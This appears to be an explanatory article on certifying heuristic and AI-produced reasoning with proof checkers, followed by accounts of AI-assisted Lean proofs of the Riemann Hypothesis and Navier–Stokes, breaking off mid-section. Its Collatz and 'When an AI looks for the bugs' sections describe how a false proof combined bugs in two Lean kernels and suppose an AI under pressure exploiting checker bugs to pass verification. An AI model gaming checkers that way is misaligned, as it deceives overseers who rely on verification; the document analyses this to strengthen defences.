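# Certifying heuristic reasoning in AI systems against formal standards

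## What it means to certify an answer found by heuristics

Heuristic reasoning often reaches the right answer but does not guarantee it. Today's AI systems work almost entirely this way. A language model writes a proof or interprets a contract using patterns from its training text, and a neural network turns sensor readings into a steering command through a long series of fitted numbers. Neither process rules out a wrong result. To certify a result is to check it against a formal standard, which is a precise statement with precise rules that a machine can apply without judgement. The standard may be a proof checker, a logic solver or a mathematical description of what a program must do. Computer scientists developed most of these ideas well before language models existed, for ordinary software that people had written and had reason not to trust.

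### Finding and checking

The number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he once had five minutes to factor 8051 in a high-school mathematics contest. He spent the first couple of minutes looking for a clever way, grew worried, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem. The clever way was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

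Finding the factors of 8051 takes insight, luck or patience, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The result is the same whether the factors came from algebra, a guess or a language model. The pair is a certificate, meaning data that lets a checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever produced it. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate, and here it only has to multiply two numbers and compare the product with 8051.

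Some certificates are less obvious. The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra points out that one can prove a number is composite without learning anything about its factors. Fermat's theorem implies that if an odd number *n* is prime, then 2 raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*. For 8051 the remainder is 2274, so 8051 is not prime. This certificate is also a short calculation, but a reader must accept the theorem to be convinced by it.

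The simplest certificate that 8053 is prime is a record of 24 failed divisions, one for each prime up to 89, since a composite number of this size must have a prime factor in that range. Number theorists know much shorter certificates, but trusting them requires more theory. A single example, such as a pair of factors, can prove that something exists, but proving that nothing exists requires an argument that covers every candidate, and in most problems of interest nobody could list them all.

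*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) makes it a design principle that an algorithm should return, with each output, an easily checked proof that this particular output is correct. An algorithm that does this is called certifying. The paper's first example asks whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program returns the colouring with a yes, and with a no it returns a closed loop made of an odd number of lines, which cannot be coloured because the colours would have to alternate around it.

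The principle came out of a bug in LEDA, a popular library of algorithms by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. In 1991 the library gained a test of whether a network can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it that had no crossing lines. The underlying algorithm was well known to be correct, but the code contained a mistake that took them some days to find. Users had trusted the program's results partly because of the algorithm's reputation.

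A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can confirm every true claim of the kind it handles. In the colouring example, soundness follows from the one-line argument about alternating colours. Completeness depends on a different theorem, that every network without a valid colouring contains an odd loop. McConnell and colleagues stress that a user who has an odd loop does not need that theorem. An incomplete checker leaves some true answers unconfirmed. Unsoundness is much more serious, because after a single false acceptance the user cannot tell which other acceptances to believe.

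### A refutation in four clauses

Propositional logic gives the cleanest case of certifying that no solution exists. Its variables are either true or false, and a clause joins variables, or their negations, by "or". A SAT solver (short for satisfiability) looks for an assignment of true and false that makes every clause in a list true at once. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses this list:

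1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No assignment satisfies all four clauses, and we can prove this by resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, at least one of their remaining parts must be true, so we can add those parts as a new clause. Clauses 1 and 2 differ only in whether *y* is negated, so they yield *x*. Clauses 3 and 4 yield "not *x*" in the same way. Resolving *x* with "not *x*" leaves the empty clause, which no assignment can make true, so the four clauses contradict one another.

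With two variables, trying all four assignments would have been as quick. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ assignments, but a refutation may still be short enough to write down. However, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for some families of formulas, even the shortest refutation by resolution grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

Modern SAT solvers use heuristics to choose which variable to set next. When they reach a contradiction, they record a new clause and backtrack. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) explains that solvers proved correct as whole programs could not match the speed of hand-optimised ones, which rely on low-level code that is extremely hard to verify. Solvers therefore began to log their deductions on each run, and a separate program checks the log.

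Successive log formats divided the work differently between solver and checker. Full resolution proofs are easy to validate but difficult to extract from today's solvers, according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016). In the DRAT format, the solver only records each clause it adds or deletes. Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, lists ease of output first among the format's goals. With DRAT, the checker must do a computationally intensive search to justify each added clause. LRAT, the successor to DRAT, adds hints that identify the earlier clauses to use. The four-clause refutation then takes two lines, one that adds *x* with the hint "1, 2" and one that adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4", where 5 is the clause *x* just added. The checker no longer has to search, so it is simple enough to verify.

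The method works even on very large proofs. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all share a colour. The answer is no, and the solver's proof takes up 200 terabytes, far too much for a person to read. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* reports that a checker, itself proved correct in the proof assistant Coq, checked the proof in reasonable time.

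Certifying an answer shifts trust from the solver to the checker, which can also be wrong. The trusted base of a certificate is everything that must be correct for the certificate to guarantee its claim. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) notes that the developers of a solver typically wrote its checker as well, so the same misunderstanding could affect both. Philipp, whose AI agents wrote new checkers together with proofs of their soundness, tested established checkers and found defects in three. One accepted the final step of a refutation without justification, and so wrongly verified that a satisfiable formula has no solution. Another, drat-trim, read the number 010 as 8 because it interpreted the leading zero as octal notation. Philipp's own trusted base is still large, including the core of a proof assistant, several compilers, the programs that read the input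 files, and the specifications themselves.

Authors sometimes enlarge the trusted base on purpose. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes an exhaustive computer search in which some clauses enter the log as "trusted additions". The checker accepts these clauses without verifying them, so their correctness depends on the program that inserted them.

### One output or every input

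A factorisation or a refutation certifies only one output. The next output may be wrong or have no certificate. This is tolerable when a user can discard a failed answer and ask again, as when searching for a mathematical proof. Certifying individual outputs is much less useful for a program that must act at once. It is better to certify such a program in advance, by proving that it behaves as required on every input in a stated set. This worst-case guarantee is stronger than good behaviour on average or on most inputs, and usually much harder to get.

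Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, showed how an untrusted producer can supply a guarantee of this kind along with a program. The computer that receives the program, called the code consumer, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then computes from the machine code a logical formula whose truth would imply safety, and checks that the attached proof proves this formula. If it does, the program can run any number of times with no further checks. Tampering with the code or the proof will normally cause validation to fail, and in the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already applied the idea to code that runs inside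 an operating system, where a stray memory access can crash the machine.

The consumer has to trust only the validator and the policy. The policy is an example of a specification, the formal statement of what an answer, a program or a network is supposed to satisfy. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The specification requires the routine to read only valid memory and leave an integer in the result register, but it does not require that integer to be the sum. A routine that returned 0 for every list would rightly pass the same check, since the policy concerns only safety.

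The imbalance between yes and no answers also appears in checking whole systems. A model checker checks whether a system can ever violate a requirement. If it finds a violation, it can show the run where it occurs, which anyone can replay, but if it finds none, most such tools only report success. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) describes how to also generate, with some extra effort, a proof that the requirement holds.

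### What an algorithm can decide

Whether a machine can settle a claim unaided depends on the language in which the claim is stated. A class of claims is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the correct yes or no answer. Propositional logic is decidable because an algorithm can, in principle, try every assignment. Linear arithmetic, which allows adding and comparing unknowns and multiplying them by fixed numbers but not by each other, is also decidable. Mojżesz Presburger gave a procedure for whole numbers in 1929.

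First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", and its formulas can describe arbitrary objects and relations. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently that no algorithm can determine, for every such formula, whether it is valid. A systematic search through all proofs will eventually find one for any valid formula, but it may run forever on an invalid one, so failing to find a proof after any given time does not show that a formula is invalid.

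Arithmetic with multiplication of whole numbers is undecidable, even for simple-looking questions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in integers. (Over the real numbers, Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for arithmetic with multiplication.) Matiyasevich's theorem limits certificates as well as algorithms. A solvable equation has an obvious certificate, its solution. If every unsolvable equation also had a proof of its unsolvability under one fixed and sound set of rules, an algorithm could decide any equation by searching for a solution and a proof side by side. The theorem rules this out, so any sound checker with fixed rules must leave some true claims of unsolvability without a certificate. A checker can still mechanically check a proof that someone has already found, which is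 why proof checkers are useful far beyond decidable problems.

Engineers who want guaranteed answers use a decidable fragment, a restricted part of a logic for which an algorithm always ends with the right yes or no. Some claims cannot be expressed in such a fragment. Linear arithmetic can express that 8051 is composite by listing 88 alternatives, from 8051 = 2*y* to 8051 = 89*y*. It cannot express "*n* is composite" with *n* left open, because that takes a product of two unknowns. A payroll rule in which both the hourly rate and the hours vary has the same problem. Whoever formalises it must fix one of the two, approximate the product, or choose a richer language and give up some of the guarantee. A good deal of AI can still be expressed, since a common type of neural network uses only linear arithmetic with case distinctions.

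### SMT solvers and proof assistants

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. Z3 is the best-known example. Given the constraints that *a* equals *b*, that *a* has some property and that *b* lacks it, an SMT solver concludes that they cannot all hold. A SAT solver inside it treats each elementary statement as a true-or-false variable, while specialised components contribute facts about numbers or equality, such as that *x* cannot be both above and below zero. To prove a claim, one asks the solver whether the claim's negation is satisfiable. If it is not, the claim is proved. In a decidable fragment, the method always yields an answer, given enough time. Outside it, the solver may stop without an answer or run indefinitely. SMT solvers are also large programs, and they can give wrong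 answers. Philipp asked Z3 for a set *B* within {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. Z3 reported that there was none, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (called Coq until 2025), is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs and checking them mechanically. Its language can express nearly all of mathematics, so it cannot be guaranteed to find proofs, and a person or another program has to supply them. The kernel, a small core that checks every proof step, is the part users need to trust. Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's notes for a lecture at MIT (2026). To prove in Lean that 3 is odd, one supplies the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1, and the kernel checks that the object built from these has the form the statement requires.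 It would check a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the same way. Freer and Subramanian conclude that an AI system can search for proofs by any method, however complicated or unreliable, because only proofs the kernel accepts count.

### Four links between a question and its certificate

A formal proxy is the formal object that a machine checks in place of the original text, argument or network. Four links connect the question someone asks to a checker's "accepted": the intended question, its formal statement, the correspondence between the formal proxy and the original, and the checker.

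Any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved this by translating the geometry into a propositional formula and using a SAT solver to refute it. A verified checker then checked the refutation. This certifies only the result about the formula, so an error in the translation would have left a valid refutation of the wrong formula. *PBLean* (2026) recounts that Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues later verified the translation in Lean.

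The problem a certificate covers can differ from the one posed for mundane reasons. Philipp describes a new SMT solver, Sundance, which ignored the commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. It combined all the assumptions, found a contradiction and issued a proof that was valid, but for the wrong problem, and a sound checker accepted it. He proposes that the checker read the original input itself and tie the certificate to that input.

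If the original is in ordinary language, no such remedy exists, because a proof of correspondence needs both sides to be formal. Autoformalization is the use of an AI model to translate ordinary language into a formal language, and a translation is faithful if it means the same as the original. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that there is no sound automated way to check faithfulness directly. Human translations are not a safe standard either. In ProofNet, a collection of 371 mathematical problems with formal versions written by people, later researchers corrected 118 mistakes, an error rate of 31.8%. The error rate in PutnamBench, whose problems come from a well-known student competition, is at least 8.6%.

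Comparing a new formal version with a trusted one is easier, but still difficult. Min and colleagues discuss one method that only unfolds definitions. In testing, it made no false matches but recognised only 30.9% of the true ones. A more permissive method recognised 48.3%, and 98.0% of its matches were correct. But a method can be too permissive to be useful. If it treats two statements as equivalent whenever each can be proved to imply the other, then all true statements are equivalent, and 1 + 1 = 2 counts as a correct formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

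Even a careful reader can miss errors in a formal statement. Lean's mathematical library defines the derivative of a function to be 0 wherever no derivative exists. This is convenient, but it allows a theorem about derivatives to hold at points where, in ordinary mathematics, the derivative is undefined. Freer and Subramanian call the general danger specification risk and recommend that someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts work on a proof.

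Even a careful reader needs to know what the question was, and that is partly a matter of judgement. Min and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a proof that a certain integral, which equals exactly 1/4, is greater than zero. A system that formalises the problem as "1/4 > 0" has written something true and mathematically equivalent. Most people would say that it has skipped the work the problem was meant to require, though an expert who can do the integral in her head might not object.

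## The Riemann Hypothesis proof in Lean and the reliability of proof checkers

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's language model. His announcement was a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments. The proof came as an archive of Lean code. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. It contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

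The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians extend this function from the values of *s* where the sum converges to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any bound is about as close to the standard estimate as possible. Maier mentions thousands of published results that assume the conjecture. Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

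A formal proof usually follows an informal one that experts already believe, but here experts had no informal proof to read. Alpöge chose the general approach, which imitates a method that worked for an analogous problem over finite fields, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea. He admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The case for the proof therefore depended on what machines could check.

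### Four criteria for a Lean proof

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, published four criteria that a Lean proof must meet before anyone should believe it. The formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, goes through the criteria and declares that the proof meets all four.

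The formal statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, and predates the proof. It says that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ an artificial value at 1, where it is normally undefined, just as it sets a derivative to 0 where none exists. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the Lean theory of zeta and L-functions, compare it with a parallel development in Isabelle, which goes further in places and proves the main properties of ζ by quite different methods. Specialists had vetted the Lean definition before November, and volunteers read it again by hand after the announcement. The formal statements of other famous problems leave far more room for dispute.

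Another, less direct test of the definition used Robin's inequality. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number *n* above 5040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878, but for 5040 the sum is 19,344, just above the bound of about 19,237. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive the inequality in Lean. The inequality involves neither ζ nor complex numbers, so if Mathlib's definition had made the hypothesis too weak, this derivation would very probably have failed.

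Compilation is the most familiar test of Lean code and the least conclusive. The system files of a Lean project fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, which, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, allows other people to compile the code independently. Dozens of people did so within about a day, and the Mathlib files that the archive uses turned out to be byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. But Lean code can also contain programs that run during compilation, usually to construct proofs automatically, and these programs run in the same process as the kernel. A malicious one could interfere with the kernel or make Lean report a success that never happened. (Faults outside the kernel can mislead as well: Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean approving a nonsensical proof because of an error in a string function.)

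The remedy is to check the proof separately from the code that produced it. Lean can export every definition, statement and proof to a plain data file in which nothing runs, and a different program can check that file on a different machine. The export of Alpöge's proof is more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Volunteers rebuilt the whole archive on an isolated machine with no network connection and got exactly the same file.

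A proof can be valid without proving the intended theorem. For example, the archive could have defined its own function named ζ, so that the last line looked like the Riemann Hypothesis but meant something trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote a short file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. A participant in an earlier discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, the record of Lean's online forum, had recommended such files because they "provide a clear target". Two tools, Comparator and the comparison function of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the file. A sceptical reader therefore needs to study only a few lines of code and the Mathlib definitions behind them, and can ignore the other 17 million lines.

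A proof can also assume its conclusion. To help readers detect this, Lean lists the axioms on which a theorem depends, and the list also shows whether the proof relies on a gap the author left with the placeholder "sorry". Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. A verification tool on Reservoir, Lean's package index, also allows these three by default. The axiom propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound makes objects equal once a construction has grouped them as equivalent, and Classical.choice picks a member from any type that has one. Mathematicians routinely use all three principles.

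The volunteers used several checkers to test the remaining question, whether the individual steps were valid. Andrew Sutherland at MIT kept a public log of the runs, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* relays his figures. The last column of the table gives the processor time each program needs to check all of Mathlib, as measured in late November by the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for Lean checkers.

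| Checker | Language | Alpöge's proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | accepted every module | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | accepted the export in about 27 min 42 s | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | accepted every module | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | accepted the export in about 3 min 15 s | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | accepted the export | 9.6 min |

The checkers nanoda and con-leche need about the same processor time on Mathlib, so the large gap between them on Alpöge's proof probably reflects how many processors each run used. Five modules initially exceeded lean4lean's limit on computation steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

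### Checkers with a proof of their own soundness

Every checker in the table is meant to reject all false proofs. The con-leche and con-ron developers have formally proved, relative to set theory, that these two checkers do.

The standard way to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a false proposition is to interpret every type in Lean's language as a set. A true proposition becomes a set with a member, and a false one becomes the empty set. One then shows, for each rule the checker applies, that if the inputs belong to the sets assigned to their types, so does the output. If the checker accepted a proof of a false proposition, that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

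The words "relative to set theory" are needed because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent theory as rich as Lean's can prove its own consistency, so any guarantee has to come from outside the theory. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory stays consistent when we add axioms that certain very large sets exist. Most mathematicians would be very surprised by a contradiction there, but nobody can rule one out without assuming something even stronger.

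A soundness proof of this kind rules out both a flaw in Lean's logic and a programming mistake in implementing it. It does not normally cover the compiler that turns the checker into machine code, or the hardware. Someone must also check the soundness proof. Con-leche is a Lean program, and if its soundness proof is also in Lean, other Lean checkers have to verify it. This is only partly circular, because an error in the soundness proof would go undetected only if it happened to trigger a bug in those checkers.

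In return, con-leche and con-ron give up some completeness. Each program rejects 94 of the arena's 97 invalid proofs and declines to judge the other three. Each accepts 144 of the 150 valid proofs and declines the other six.

### The runs still going on 22 November, and the Clay prize

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier is more cautious a day later, reporting that the official kernel had accepted every module separately but that two runs over the full export, one in a "paranoid" setting, had not produced a result. The kernel stages of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not produced a result either. No check had rejected the proof, and some delay was to be expected, because Alpöge's export is about ten times the size of Mathlib's and a single pass of the official kernel would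 take around six hours at the arena's rate.

These runs were unlikely to change confidence in the proof much, because the same kernel had already accepted each part and four other programs had accepted the whole. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, wrote on 29 November that several teams had checked the proof. On 2 December, however, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still described completed formal verification as a condition for receiving the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize.

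The institute has not decided what to do. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era". A Lean archive without a paper does not fit these rules well. The two-year wait gives mathematicians time to read a proof and look for mistakes, but here they have almost nothing to read, and the checkers have already excluded the mistakes that reading usually uncovers.

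### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a disproof of another famous conjecture, and the disproof was wrong.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry", and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explained the failure in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

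The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, could be a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because it uses another inductive type, the list. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type, in this case to replace "list of family trees". Some types have phantom parameters, which do not appear in any of the rules for building their members. The kernel dropped these parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, and it never checked the expressions supplied for them.

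Lean treats propositions as types and proofs as members of those types, so if it leaves an expression unchecked, it can accept an expression of the wrong type as a proof of something it does not prove. Here that led to a proof of False, from which every statement follows, not only the Collatz conjecture.

Nobody would have run into this bug by accident. Lean's front end, the part that processes what a user writes, catches the faulty expression, so only a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel can reach the bug. But exporting the proof did not help in this case. According to Lean's release notes, the bug works even against Comparator.

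Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that extracts a field from a data structure names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. The disproof exploited this bug by placing an expression with a wrong type name where the official kernel did not check.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before the Lean bug became known. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour and then issued new releases. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported the kernel's handling of inductive types.

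The episode is directly relevant to the November proof because, according to Maier, some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that bypass the usual front-end checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. This is legitimate in principle, but the Collatz disproof was accepted by the same general route, so the volunteers had good reason to run so many checkers.

### More kernels or smaller ones

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works. The false proof needed a different bug in each of two implementations, and a user with current versions of both programs would have been safe. Lean's developers have promised to work more on hardening and testing checkers and on independent implementations. The arena now has 36 entries, in languages that include Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

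Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses the affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He objects to how much a kernel like Lean's has to do, though he says he is not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In Isabelle's tradition, the kernel provides a small number of elementary steps, and the machinery for inductive types sits outside it and must build everything from those steps. If that machinery has a bug, it attempts a step that the kernel rejects, and the user sees an error message. In Lean the machinery is part of the kernel, so a comparable bug produced a proof of False. The drawback of the smaller kernel is that the machinery has more to construct and the kernel has more steps to check.

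Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, recalls that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel than Rocq's, partly because of periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq, caused by many features interacting in complicated ways. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. In a discussion of how many lines of Lean must be trusted, a participant in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) remarked that Lean's core had also grown between Lean 3 and Lean 4, and that trust in it had fallen as a result.

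Paulson seems right about where such bugs come from, and de Moura seems right about what to do once a large community depends on a large kernel. A checker with a soundness proof partly satisfies both, because the checker's complexity matters less when a proof covers it.

### When an AI looks for the bugs

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, but the arena's results give some reason to doubt this. Six of its 36 entries, written in five different programming languages, accept the same invalid proof, which depends on a subtle rule about when two proofs count as equal. None of the six is in the table above, and several are plainly experimental. Still, programmers who work from the same description of Lean, or from each other's code, can misread a rule in the same way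 even when they use different programming languages.

An even bigger problem is that using independent checkers protects mainly against accidental errors. If two checkers each went wrong on one proof in a thousand, independently and at random, both would go wrong on only one in a million. But an attacker, or an AI system under pressure to deliver a proof by any means, can read both checkers' source code, find one bug in each and construct a proof that triggers both. Each extra checker then adds only the work of finding one more bug, rather than multiplying the difficulty.

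The same proof has to exploit a bug in each checker, which gives some protection. But #14576 was easy to combine with another bug because the official kernel ignored the expression completely, so an attacker could fill it with whatever would fool the other checker. Lean's release notes make this point and urge anyone who might face a malicious proof to update nanoda as well.

It is not clear how deliberate the combination was. Kumar believes the timing was coincidental but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the bugs surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had recently become available. Other evidence supports his view. Only days before, Lean's developers had released version 4.32.1 to fix another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026).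 Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so checking an export was enough to prevent the exploit. Lean's later list of kernel fixes includes other bugs that survive the export, and it names external checkers such as nanoda as the safeguard against them.

The same searches also help the people who maintain the checkers. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the arena. One of these appears to reproduce #14576, and one experimental entry still accepts it. Defenders also benefit because an export is a fixed file. If a false proof gets past the checkers of 2026, anyone can run it through those of 2027, so its author needs bugs that stay unnoticed.

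Alpöge's proof could be false only if it exploited errors in the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and also passed two checkers whose soundness proofs leave little to exploit except the compiler and the machine. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". That seems fair, probably more because of the two soundness proofs than because of the number of checkers.

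### A proof that nobody can explain

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI.

Alpöge has done little to make the archive look readable. His note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which many people took seriously until he said he was joking. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expects much of it to prove unnecessary. Datta reports that one team has already compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would be less than half a percent of the original. If that figure holds up, specialists may be able to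 study the proof in a reasonable time, though that much Lean code would still not amount to an explanation.

Claude had already produced a proof on this scale in September, when dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days and proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had known why the theorem is true since Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and the Lean code added certainty to an argument that experts could already teach.

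Number theorists are certain that the Riemann Hypothesis is true before they understand how its proof works. They can now drop the words "assuming the Riemann Hypothesis" from many theorems, but they cannot yet say which of Alpöge's ingredients are essential or what else the method might prove. The archive covers ζ and the Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists expect the same pattern of zeros in much broader families of functions, and someone will have to understand how this proof works to find out whether it extends to them.

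## The Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and the choice of the formal statement

On 8 September 2026, ten weeks before the Riemann announcement, OpenAI claimed to have solved another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The problem is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by predicting infinite speed. Both announcements came with a Lean proof. Hardly anyone disputed the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians still disagree about whether OpenAI answered the right Navier–Stokes question. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI also published a prose proof, which readers could compare with the Lean code. It runs to 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

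OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the proof came about. From 1 September, the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Nearly 100 of them first showed, in about 50 hours, that solutions of the Euler equations, the frictionless version of Navier–Stokes, can break down. OpenAI then shifted agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT‑6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for them.

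### Fefferman's four alternatives

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  div *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and *f* is an external force such as gravity. The term (*u*·∇)*u* describes how the fluid carries its own momentum along, and div *u* = 0 means that the fluid is incompressible.

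In the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | none | every smooth initial velocity has a solution that stays smooth forever |
| B | repeating in each direction | none | the same |
| C | infinite | smooth, and fades quickly with distance and time | for some initial velocity and some force, no such solution exists |
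| D | repeating in each direction | smooth, repeats in space and fades with time | the same |

In infinite space, the initial velocity must also fade quickly with distance, and a solution counts only if its total energy stays bounded.

OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D. In its construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner. The fluid's speed grows without bound in finite time while its energy stays finite. C is not the negation of A, although the company calls its result a disproof. Both could be true, because A concerns fluids with no external force and C allows one.

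C also requires that no admissible solution exist, so the proof must do more than construct a flow that blows up. It must rule out a different flow that has the same initial state and force but stays smooth. A uniqueness argument does this by showing that any such flow would coincide with the constructed one until the speed becomes unbounded.

### Whether the force is a loophole

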